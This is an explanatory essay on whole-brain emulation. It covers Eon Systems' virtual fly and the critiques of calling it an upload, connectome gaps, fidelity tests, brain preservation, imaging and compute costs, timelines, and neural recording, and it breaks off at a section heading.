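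On 7 March 2026, Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, grooming itself and eating banana, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. The next day its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). On 10 March the company explained the demonstration in more detail in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

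Eon's engineers, led by Shiu, had joined the model from 2024 to an existing virtual body. They ran the two in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. The fly touches sugar, for example, or "virtual dust" collects on its antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
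4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

A model neuron could fire six times in those 15 milliseconds without receiving any new information from the body, and Eon concedes that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the nervous system, and Eon used a handful of them. DNa01 and DNa02 controlled steering, oDN1 set the walking speed, and antennal descending neurons triggered grooming. Feeding depended on MN9, the same motor neuron as in the sugar experiment. The engineers set by hand how much a given amount of firing changed the turning speed, for example, and they describe such settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen".

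Walking controllers, not the brain model, determined how the legs moved. These were programs already trained to imitate real flies. They and the simulated body came from *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024), and Eon modified the controllers slightly. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this work. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The company called the flickering visual system "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

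Andregg's post also claimed that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That figure comes from the 2024 paper, whose model had no body. It measures how often predictions about feeding and grooming circuits agreed with experiments, not how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matched a real fly's. Eon's first announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave 95%. *Муха на экране* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, notes that this number is not in the paper. It might come from the 101 correct answers out of 106, but Eon did not say so in the announcement.

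### The dispute over the word

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston made the main case against Eon in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026). The body already had controllers for walking and grooming, so almost any signal that triggered the right one at the right time would have produced fly-like behaviour. A short script would have worked as well: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk. The brain model may have been doing something meaningful, but no one could tell from the video.

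The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, added in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that such a body can hide a brain model's mistakes. The walking controller turns even a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain into a neat step. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at any moment.

Andregg replied in an interview with The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and comes in levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that if this was a partial upload, so was the 2024 brain model before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses anatomical connections. Andregg is surely right that a copy can be better or worse, but calling a model an upload implies that it copies a particular animal. Eon had no evidence that its fly resembled the female in the FlyWire map more than it resembled any other fly.

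Shiu was more cautious. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026), he told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was not a full copy of a fly, and that he would prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". "Embodied model" is accurate, but "digital twin" is not, because a digital twin needs a living original and the fly this one was based on was long dead. Shiu had also co-written the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which lists plasticity, neuromodulation and neurons with several compartments among the minimum requirements for an emulation, all of which Eon's fly lacks.

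In its technical post, Eon is candid about nearly all of this and warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. The announcement, which reached far more people, was less candid. By autumn 2026, the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Within weeks of Eon's video, Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made the critics' point with their own demonstration. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they used a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk.

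They randomly connected 148 sensors on the virtual fly to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team left the worm's own connections unchanged and trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bringing the fly's joint movements closer to those of real walking flies.

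The result walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues therefore argue that the worm's connectome merely supplied varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

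They did not try a random network. In comments eLife published with the preprint, reviewers asked them to, and suggested shuffling the worm's connections or replacing the worm with a simple dynamical system. One reviewer was not convinced that the model was meaningless, because worm circuits can produce rhythms, walking is rhythmic, and training might have made use of a real rhythm in the network. If so, it would be harder to train a worm's connectome to navigate by sight.

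How much this counts against Eon depends on how it built its fly. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to connect the pieces, as Brunton's team did, but Eon's post describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, told the magazine that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to check.

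Realistic movement doesn't require a brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies, controlled by an artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies.

Anyone who presents a connectome driving a body should run the same system again with the connections shuffled, and again with a random network, keeping the sensors, the body and the amount of training the same. If the animal behaves just as well, its behaviour is no evidence that the connectome's wiring matters. For Eon's fly, the result might depend on the behaviour. Shuffling would probably stop it feeding, since in the 2024 model shuffling nearly always stopped the sugar neurons from activating MN9. It might make little difference to how the walk looks, because the walk comes from the controllers. Even if feeding did depend on the wiring, that wouldn't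 show that feeding needs anything as complicated as a fly's brain, since a one-line script would also make the fly eat.

### What the map leaves out

Some of the gaps in Eon's fly come from the map it used, FlyWire, which covers only the brain. Newer maps are filling these gaps. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, described earlier connectomes to The Transmitter as "kind of a brain in a vat", and helped to lead a new one that links the fly's nervous system to its body. In September 2026 researchers published a connectome of a male fly's nervous system with 166,700 neurons, according to Троицкий вариант. With a map of the nerve cord, modellers could start replacing the ready-made controllers.

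A better map of the same kind won't fill the other gaps. Synapse counts are only a proxy for connection strength. The 2024 fly model assumes that ten synapses between one pair of neurons have the same strength as ten between any other pair, differing only in whether they excite or inhibit, but real synapses vary in strength.

The effect of a transmitter also depends on its receptor. In the worm, a neuron called SAAD releases acetylcholine, which usually excites other neurons. But its target, OLL, has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, which inhibits the cell. Randi and colleagues confirmed that stimulating SAAD quietened OLL. Another worm neuron, AFD, can inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but on balance excites it because it also releases a peptide.

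A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, partly because of neuromodulators. Eon's fly has almost no internal state of this kind. It also has no glia, the non-neuronal cells that support and regulate neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say the functional importance of glia is still poorly understood, so nobody can say how much their absence matters.

For anyone who hopes to live as an upload, the most serious omission is plasticity. A connectome may contain the results of past learning, but not the rules by which experience will change the synapses next. The connections never change in the 2024 fly model or in Eon's version of it, and Andregg acknowledged that the fly cannot form long-term memories. A person copied this way might keep old memories and hold a thought in mind while the relevant neurons stayed active, but would lose each new experience once that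 activity died away.

To add plasticity, a modeller would need to know when a synapse strengthens or weakens, by how much, how long the change lasts, and which neuromodulators have to be present. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that activity also switches genes on and off, which can create new synapses and remove unused ones. Researchers cannot watch any of these changes happen in a dead brain, so they would have to learn the rules from other, living animals and hope that the scan contained enough clues to work out which rule applied to which synapse.

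### How to tell whether an animal has been uploaded

Linssen and Koene propose testing both an emulation's neural activity and its behaviour. The neural tests would compare how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes, which neurons tend to fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. For human behaviour, they suggest existing tests of memory, language, planning and movement, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original person's results rather than score highly, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

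They also recommend comparing alternative versions of the model. For instance, too long a time step can artificially make neurons fire together. If shortening the step changes the results, the original results were partly a product of the software. They think even a model that passed every test might not be faithful, because the tests could have missed something.

Zeleznikow-Johnston sets a demanding standard for a fly. An upload should be able to do everything the original could and respond to new situations as it would have. A neuroscientist should also be able to look inside, find realistic activity, and run experiments whose results hold for living flies. (As with any emulation, noise rules out an exact match.)

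The fly's internal compass is one useful thing to look for inside a model. As a fly turns, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons and tracks which way the animal is facing. The script that grooms when there is dust would have no such bump. A model about as simple as Shiu's has already reproduced the bump, so a model can pass this test. The Carboncopies Foundation would ask for the compass too, as well as realistic changes between internal states and the memories of the individual animal. It says that without these, the result is a generic model.

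An experiment on memory would test this last point most directly. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, then scan them and build the emulations without knowing which fly had learned what. If each emulation avoided the right smell, the scans must have captured something that differed between individuals. The researchers would also need recordings from the same flies while alive, to check the emulations' internal activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe data that combine structure and function from one animal as exceptionally rare. They could then try to teach each emulation to avoid a new smell. A model with frozen connections might pass the memory test by inheriting what the fly had learned, but it would fail to learn the new smell.

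## What it would take to scan and run a human brain

To copy a person's brain, researchers would have to preserve it, image it finely enough to show every synapse, trace each neuron through the images, and find a computer big enough to run the result. They could repeat a memory test on as many flies as they needed, but a person has only one brain, which starts to break down soon after the heart stops and would be destroyed by scanning.

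### Preserving the brain

Ice damages brain tissue, so cryonics organisations, which store people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, replace much of the water with antifreeze. Unfortunately, antifreeze enters the brain slowly and draws water out of it, so the brain shrinks. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation largely avoids this by fixing the tissue in place first:

1. Technicians wash out the blood and pump in glutaraldehyde, which locks the proteins together within minutes.
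2. Over several hours they add more and more antifreeze. The tissue is already fixed, so it keeps its shape much better.
3. They cool the brain to about −135 °C, where the fluid inside turns to glass instead of ice. At that temperature it should keep for centuries.

Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published this method in 2015. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity, had offered prizes for preserving a whole brain's wiring. After checking samples under an electron microscope, it awarded one prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and another for a pig brain in 2018. Glutaraldehyde kills every cell it fixes, so nobody could warm up such a brain and restart it, but scan-and-copy doesn't require that.

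McIntyre co-founded Nectome to develop the method for people. In 2018 he described the procedure as "100 percent fatal", because the company hoped to begin it while a terminally ill client was still alive, under assisted-dying laws. Within weeks, MIT ended its research contract with Nectome, saying that neuroscientists didn't yet know whether any method preserved all the molecules involved in memory.

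The company wanted to start early because delay damages the brain. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. Most thought the synapses of a cooled brain would become impossible to trace between a few hours and a few days after cardiac arrest. (The question could mean either the point at which 95% of synapses are lost or the point at which more than 5% are.) Practitioners call conditions "ideal" if a team can begin within ten minutes of the heart stopping. It would be better still to begin before legal death, as researchers routinely do with laboratory animals.

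Of the 21 practitioners who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Seventeen also said they would be at least 95% confident that most of a person's memories had survived if the wiring could be traced in enough parts of the brain. Four said no indirect measurement could convince them. One wanted experiments showing that when wiring is preserved in mammals, memory is too. It seems reasonable to want that evidence before paying for the procedure. McKenzie and colleagues expect people in the field to be more optimistic than other scientists, and several of the paper's authors work for preservation organisations, including Nectome.

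Zeleznikow-Johnston put similar questions to a broader group of 312 neuroscientists in a survey published in 2025. About 70% agreed that connections and their strengths are the main basis of long-term memory, though they disagreed about which physical details matter. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, build an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

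### Imaging every synapse

A brain scan has to show details 10 to 20 nanometres across to capture the thinnest fibres. Nearly all existing connectomes were made with electron microscopes. Technicians stain the tissue with a heavy metal to make the cell membranes visible, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice and stack the pictures into a three-dimensional image, made of voxels instead of pixels.

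The fastest of these microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they can capture 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once you allow for maintenance and changing samples. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, so 20 machines averaging 200 million voxels a second each would need about four years to scan it. Each machine can cost up to $10 million.

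Electron microscopes also show very little about molecules. They reveal that a synapse is there, but not which receptors it has.

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that would otherwise be too small. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the proteins apart. A method called LICONN expands tissue about 16 times in each direction, or about 4,000 times in volume, so a human brain would fill about five cubic metres. LICONN resolves details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth, and allows neurons to be traced about as accurately as with electron microscopy. Labelling proteins in the same sample also showed which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

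LICONN is slow so far. Its makers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would take almost 900,000 years to scan a human brain. But they used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. Another system, ExA-SPIM, costs about $175,000 to $250,000 and records voxels 56 times as fast, though its images are far too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a microscope that combines its speed with LICONN's resolution. If someone managed to, 16,000 of them could scan a human brain in a year, at a projected cost of $3 billion to $4 billion for the microscopes alone.

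### Protein barcodes

Someone following a fibre through thousands of images can easily lose it, especially where a slice is damaged. Protein barcodes can help them find it again. Researchers use viruses to give neurons the genes for a set of marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if a gap separates them.

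E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, combines 18 such proteins with fivefold tissue expansion in its PRISM method. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour.

If each protein is simply present or absent, 18 of them give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. A human brain would need more proteins. Using 25 would give about 34 million combinations, so on average some 2,500 neurons would share each one. Most of this sharing would be harmless, because software can usually assign two fragments on opposite sides of the brain to different cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons would share a combination with a neuron they connect to, and those would be harder to separate.

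Getting the genes into the neurons is a bigger problem. One of the better viruses, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5% to 20% of cells in the brain. Only living cells can make the proteins, so anyone who wanted a barcoded brain would need the treatment before death, and it would be too late for people whose brains are already fixed and in storage. This is an awkward limitation for scan-and-copy, because many of the hopes for cheap brain mapping depend on barcodes.

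### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

Researchers have used electron microscopes to image about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex, at a resolution that shows synapses.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Visual cortex | Temporal cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery |
| Cells found | About 120,000 neurons | About 16,000 cells |
| Synapses detected by software | 523 million | 150 million |
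| Checked by people | Over 1,700 axons by January 2025 | 104 neurons |
| Image data | Over 1 petabyte | 1.4 petabytes |
| Share of whole brain | About 0.2% | About 0.00009% |

(An axon is a neuron's output fibre. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

Zanichelli and colleagues give two inconsistent values for the last figure, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The human sample has a volume of about 1.05 cubic millimetres, which is 0.0000875% of a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres (1.2 million cubic millimetres). Their first value is therefore about right, and the second is almost 90 times too small.

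Checking by people matters most for the cost. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick, and a single tracing mistake can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong cell. Software traces the fibres first, then people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Proofreading the human sample took experts over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that pace, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people.

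Before preserving the mouse tissue, the team recorded about 75,000 of the animal's neurons while it was awake, so researchers can compare what a neuron did with how it was wired. The human sample has no such recordings. Nobody can record all of a human brain's neurons in this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible. As with plasticity, a human emulation would have to rely on rules learned from animals.

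### The price of a mouse

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest projects under way in 2025 were aiming to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain, so every price for mapping a whole one is a projection.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading it would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole job would take up to 17 years. Schons once found the idea of brain emulation absurd because of this estimate, but in the Asimov Press essay he argues that mapping a mouse brain could now take about five years and cost about $100 million. He attributes the change to expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research that does much of the proofreading.

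A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so $100 million works out at about $1.40 per neuron, including preparing the tissue, imaging it and proofreading the result. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on larval zebrafish have brought this down to about $100, but mouse neurons are larger and more tangled. For one of the hardest types, proofreading just the nearby branches of the axon took about 40 hours, which would cost $400 even at $10 an hour.

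PATHFINDER could account for much of the fall, since its makers report that it speeds up proofreading 84-fold. The Asimov Press essay puts PATHFINDER's speed at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would need about 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, that is $74 million, which is most of Schons's budget and doesn't include microscopes. On these figures, $100 million is possible only if nearly everything else is very cheap or the software improves again.

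The three advances also have yet to work together on a large piece of tissue. Google's team tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, not on expanded, barcoded tissue. The PRISM sample was about 50,000 times smaller than a mouse brain, and the LICONN sample about 500,000 times smaller. There is some reason for optimism, because software developed for electron microscopy worked well on LICONN's expanded tissue. Still, Wellcome's estimate was for methods that researchers were already using, while Schons's depends on methods that researchers have so far used only on tiny samples.

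### From a mouse to a human

Even at Schons's price of $1.40 per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $120 billion. Scaling by volume instead of neuron count roughly doubles this estimate, because a human brain is at least 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, the total would be $8.6 trillion.

The number of electron microscopes needed would also be a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 of them, and compare the facilities needed to modern semiconductor factories. The estimate is consistent with the speeds above, since one machine scanning 100 to 200 million voxels a second would take between 190,000 and 380,000 years to scan 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

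At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the size of the brain. A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, and one estimate put the world's total digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. But one compression method shrinks electron microscope images 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to roughly 20 exabytes. The largest data centres can hold several exabytes, so storing the compressed images would be expensive but possible.

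To finish the scan in a year, the microscopes would have to send about 600 trillion bits a second before compression. Google has moved 13,000 trillion bits a second inside a data centre, so a project that compressed its images and processed them on site could handle this rate. Labelling proteins in several colours multiplies the data, since each colour needs its own set of images.

### How many processors

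Once the tracing is finished, the images can go into storage and the emulation can run from the far smaller list of neurons, synapses and settings. A rough calculation gives the computing power it would need. Take 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses. Update everything 10,000 times for each second of the brain's time. If each synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per update, the synapses need

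170 × 10¹² × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The neurons add about 3 × 10¹⁷, only 2% of the total, for a sum of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in very large numbers, can do up to 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second. (It is much faster at multiplying the dense grids of numbers that language models use, but a brain's scattered connections don't fit that pattern.) It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from it. Each of these limits gives a different number of chips:

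| What the chips have to do | Calculation | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| All the arithmetic, in real time | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ | About 209,000 |
| Hold 3 petabytes | 3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ | 37,500 |
| Hold 5 petabytes | 5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ | 62,500 |
| Read 16 bytes per synapse at every update | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3 × 10¹² | About 9 million |

Three to five petabytes allows about 18 to 29 bytes per synapse, enough to store its strength, its target and some record of its recent activity.

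AI companies already run clusters of about 200,000 chips, so the processing power looks affordable for a very rich organisation. But the last row shows that the obvious way to write the program would leave most of the chips idle until data arrived. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main limits on emulating mammalian brains.

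Most of that reading is unnecessary, because most synapses are inactive at any given moment. Human neurons at rest typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second. A better program would update a synapse only when a spike arrived, and calculate in one step how the synapse had changed since the previous spike. If each update takes 100 operations and neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is less than the neurons need, and about 5,000 chips could handle all the arithmetic.

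Those 5,000 chips, however, wouldn't have enough memory to hold the emulation, which would still need 37,500 to 62,500 chips. To fit on 10,000 chips, it would have to be compressed to 0.8 petabytes, or fewer than five bytes per synapse. Engineers might delete the weakest synapses or store every number less precisely. But weak synapses may hold memories too, and nobody has shown that a brain model would still behave correctly after such compression.

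All these totals depend on assumptions about biology. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and at the high end the memory requirement would be almost six times larger. The 1.4 × 10¹⁹ figure leaves out long-term plasticity. If the emulation had to track individual molecules, none of these chip counts would apply.

Running the emulation faster than real time would be harder because the chips have to exchange spikes and stay in step at every update. They have 100 millionths of a second for each update at normal speed, with 10,000 updates a second, and would have only 10 millionths at ten times that speed. Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic, but more chips would then have to coordinate at each update.

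### The largest simulations so far

The biggest brain models show that computers can simulate very large networks, but their makers had to guess most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built a model of part of a young rat's cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Without a connectome, the team placed computer-generated neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the numbers looked right. The model's activity resembled real cortical activity in several ways, but the wrong settings could have produced the same resemblance.

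A smaller model from the Allen Institute, published in 2020, drew more heavily on measurements from the region it represented, the mouse's visual cortex. It had about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about how the region was wired. A later study found that the model got one kind of electrical signal wrong. Correcting this required adjusting the strengths of connections and adding feedback from other regions.

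In November 2025, the Allen Institute and a Japanese team led by Tadashi Yamazaki presented a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has about as many neurons as a real mouse cortex, but nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex, so they too had to estimate which individual neurons connect.

Yamazaki had earlier simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on more than 80,000 processors. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time and had only about 80 synapses per neuron. It reproduced some features of a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene.

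The more ambitious Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain. The team adjusted it until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. Zanichelli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 with the real scans across the cortex, where 1 would be perfect. This is evidence that activity in the model's regions rises and falls together somewhat as it does in a real brain, but it is hardly any evidence about the model's neurons. The scans measure blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, and the model divides the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing a huge number of neurons. Many different patterns of individual spikes would produce the same average.

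### When it might happen

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million supercomputer could run a human brain. They gave 2019 for a network of spiking neurons, 2033 for a model that included electrical activity within each cell, and 2044 for one that also tracked small molecules. These dates were for the hardware alone. The 2019 date proved too optimistic. They assumed a spiking network would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would take about 15,000 H100 GPUs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

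In the Asimov Press essay, Schons thinks the first models of simple animals such as flies could arrive within years, and that a human brain will likely run on a computer within "the next few decades". He expects it to behave indistinguishably from a living brain. This forecast is about human brains in general, and a faithful copy of a particular person could take longer. It also depends on enormous investment in a field where, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation.

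The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey were more pessimistic. Their median dates were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They expected the worm to take about 20 years, even though its wiring diagram came out in 1986. If they are right about the worm, mapping a mouse brain in five years would still leave most of the work to do.

The survey's forecast is the least tied to a particular budget or technology, though neuroscientists are not necessarily good at predicting either. Schons knows the technology better, but people who spend a year working on a plan tend to underestimate how long it will take. None of the three forecasts can account for how much detail an emulation needs, which is unknown and could easily add decades.

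Advanced AI could make all of these dates wrong. Many people who work on AI expect it to match human researchers well before 2050. If they are right, such systems will probably exist before anyone has scanned a human brain, and could do much of the remaining work. They could take over proofreading, where AI has already made the largest savings. They could also design better microscopes, choose the most informative experiments and write more efficient simulations. Work that would take a few hundred human specialists several decades might take a few years.

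Some steps would still be slow, however clever the researchers. Somebody would have to build thousands of microscopes. Preparing tissue for expansion takes four or five days, and neurons grown in a dish to study plasticity take months to mature. Testing whether an emulated mouse learns like a real one over three months requires watching a real one for three months. A sensible team would finish with mice before destroying a person's brain, so these delays would come one after another. Even with superhuman help, finishing the whole project in a year would be fast.

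The argument doesn't guarantee that emulation would follow. An AI that could do a scientist's job might remove much of the commercial reason to emulate human workers, leaving demand mainly from people who want to live on and researchers who want to study brains. It might also discover that emulation requires far more detail than anyone had hoped. And even a very capable AI couldn't recover a memory from a brain already in storage if the memory depended on something the glutaraldehyde failed to preserve.

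## What neural interfaces could contribute

Neurons in a preserved brain no longer fire, so researchers have to record their activity while the person is still alive. A neural interface, a device that records from or stimulates living nervous tissue, could do this for some neurons. Some people hope that interfaces will also make gradual replacement possible, or connect the brain to an artificial extension that the mind could slowly move into. Recording already works on a small scale. The closest thing to replacement so far is a memory device that researchers have tested in people with epilepsy. Nobody has tried to move a mind into an extension.

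### Recording a living brain

Researchers building an emulation need recordings at two stages. First they adjust whatever the scan leaves open, such as how readily each neuron fires, until the model's activity resembles the recorded activity. Then they check the model against recordings they had set aside. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recording alone is often not enough for the first stage, and that researchers also need to stimulate chosen neurons and see what changes. Biologists can do this with light in genetically altered worms and mice, but not safely in people.

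Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Neurons followed at once | Share of the total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 | About half | About 2 images a second |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80,000 | About 80% of the brain | Usually 1 to 4 images a second |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million, all in the cortex | About 1% of the brain | 2 images a second |
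| Human | About 100 during surgery, perhaps 1,000 with an implant | About 0.000001% | Fast enough for single spikes |

The animal figures come from microscopes that film neurons glowing as calcium enters them. Calcium levels change too slowly to show every spike, and the mouse's head has to be clamped in place. When a mouse can run freely, the count drops to about 1,000 neurons.

To compare such different methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of samples a second, counting no more than 200 samples a second for any method. They don't give a figure for the human brain, but it is easy to work out:

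86 billion neurons × 200 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ samples a second.

An implant that recorded 1,000 neurons would reach 2 × 10⁵. Recording every neuron in a human brain this way would take 86 million implants.

The number of neurons that researchers can record with wired electrodes has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from 1,000 neurons to the brain's 86 billion would take about 185 years. Progress on the combined measure has been faster, roughly a hundredfold since 2008, but much of it came from optical methods that nobody can use on single neurons in a living person.

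### Heat, volume and light

*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examines the obstacles to recording every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second. It considers several methods, all of which fall short by a factor of ten or much more.

Heat limits any method that puts electronics or strong light inside the skull. Brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage. For a mouse that allows about 40 milliwatts, when the brain itself runs on about 15. Shared among 75 million neurons, the allowance is half a nanowatt each. Implanted electronics would have had to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to stay within it. (The team suspected that the true limit was somewhat higher, since their estimate left out some of the ways a brain loses heat.)

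The volume of the hardware turned out to matter less. As a first guess, the team assumed that a brain could tolerate losing 1% of its space to hardware. A spike's voltage falls by almost two thirds for every 28 micrometres of distance from the cell, so an electrode picks up little beyond about 130 micrometres. Around 800 neurons lie within that distance, but software can tell only about ten of them apart. A mouse would therefore need 7.5 million electrodes. Their wires would fit into 1% of the brain if each had a radius of 200 nanometres, which chip factories can easily make.

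The same calculation for a human brain gives 8.6 billion electrodes. If the wires averaged five centimetres long, they would need a radius of about 100 nanometres, and their combined length would exceed the distance to the Moon. They would fit in the brain, but they would have to be inserted without blocking the blood vessels.

Recording with light avoids the wires, but brain tissue scatters it. Visible light gives a clear picture only a few hundred micrometres down, and infrared reaches one or two millimetres. The usual infrared method needs an intense pulse for each neuron in each frame. At 0.1 billionths of a joule per pulse, imaging every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second would deliver about 10 watts, or 250 times the heat limit. In a human, infrared wouldn't reach the bottom of the cortex in most places, and the neurons would need new genes to make them glow.

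Marblestone and colleagues described these as first approximations and expected people to find ways around some of them. Their work found a very large engineering shortfall but no law of physics against whole-brain recording, so Zanichelli and colleagues may go too far in concluding that it will never happen in humans. But anyone planning an emulation this century would be wise to assume that they won't have such a recording.

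Even a small recording of the original brain could help check an emulation's accuracy. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of a whole country from 1,000 people, to within about three percentage points, almost regardless of the country's size. In the same way, 1,000 neurons recorded before death could show how often an emulation's neurons behave like the originals. The sample would have to be spread across the brain, however, and present implants put all their electrodes within a few millimetres of each other. The scan would also have to show which neuron each electrode had recorded.

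### Digital twins

A digital twin should be easier to make because its makers can keep measuring the original. In a review described in the University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026), Ruohan Zhang and colleagues propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale". They argue that a twin's fidelity depends much less on the number of neurons in the model than on how fine the measurements behind it are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether they can be kept up to date. On this view, the 86 billion neurons in the Fudan model add little to its fidelity, because a coarse MRI scan determined so little about them.

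Zhang's team suggests combining electron microscopy of a few small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the whole brain. But electron microscopy requires removed tissue, and a living person can provide only what a surgeon had to remove anyway. Most of the fine detail would have to come from other people, so the twin's resemblance to the person it models would depend mainly on the MRI scan.

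So far, digital twins of the brain don't match individual people very well. In an article carried by MedBound Times, scientists who build these models write that most twins perform barely better than they would with a random stranger's wiring diagram. They worry that doctors will test treatments on a twin that doesn't represent the patient.

A scan-and-copy team could get far better measurements of the wiring than are available for any twin, because dead tissue can sit under a microscope for years. But its measurements of activity would be no better, and it could never update them.

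### Fitting a model to activity alone

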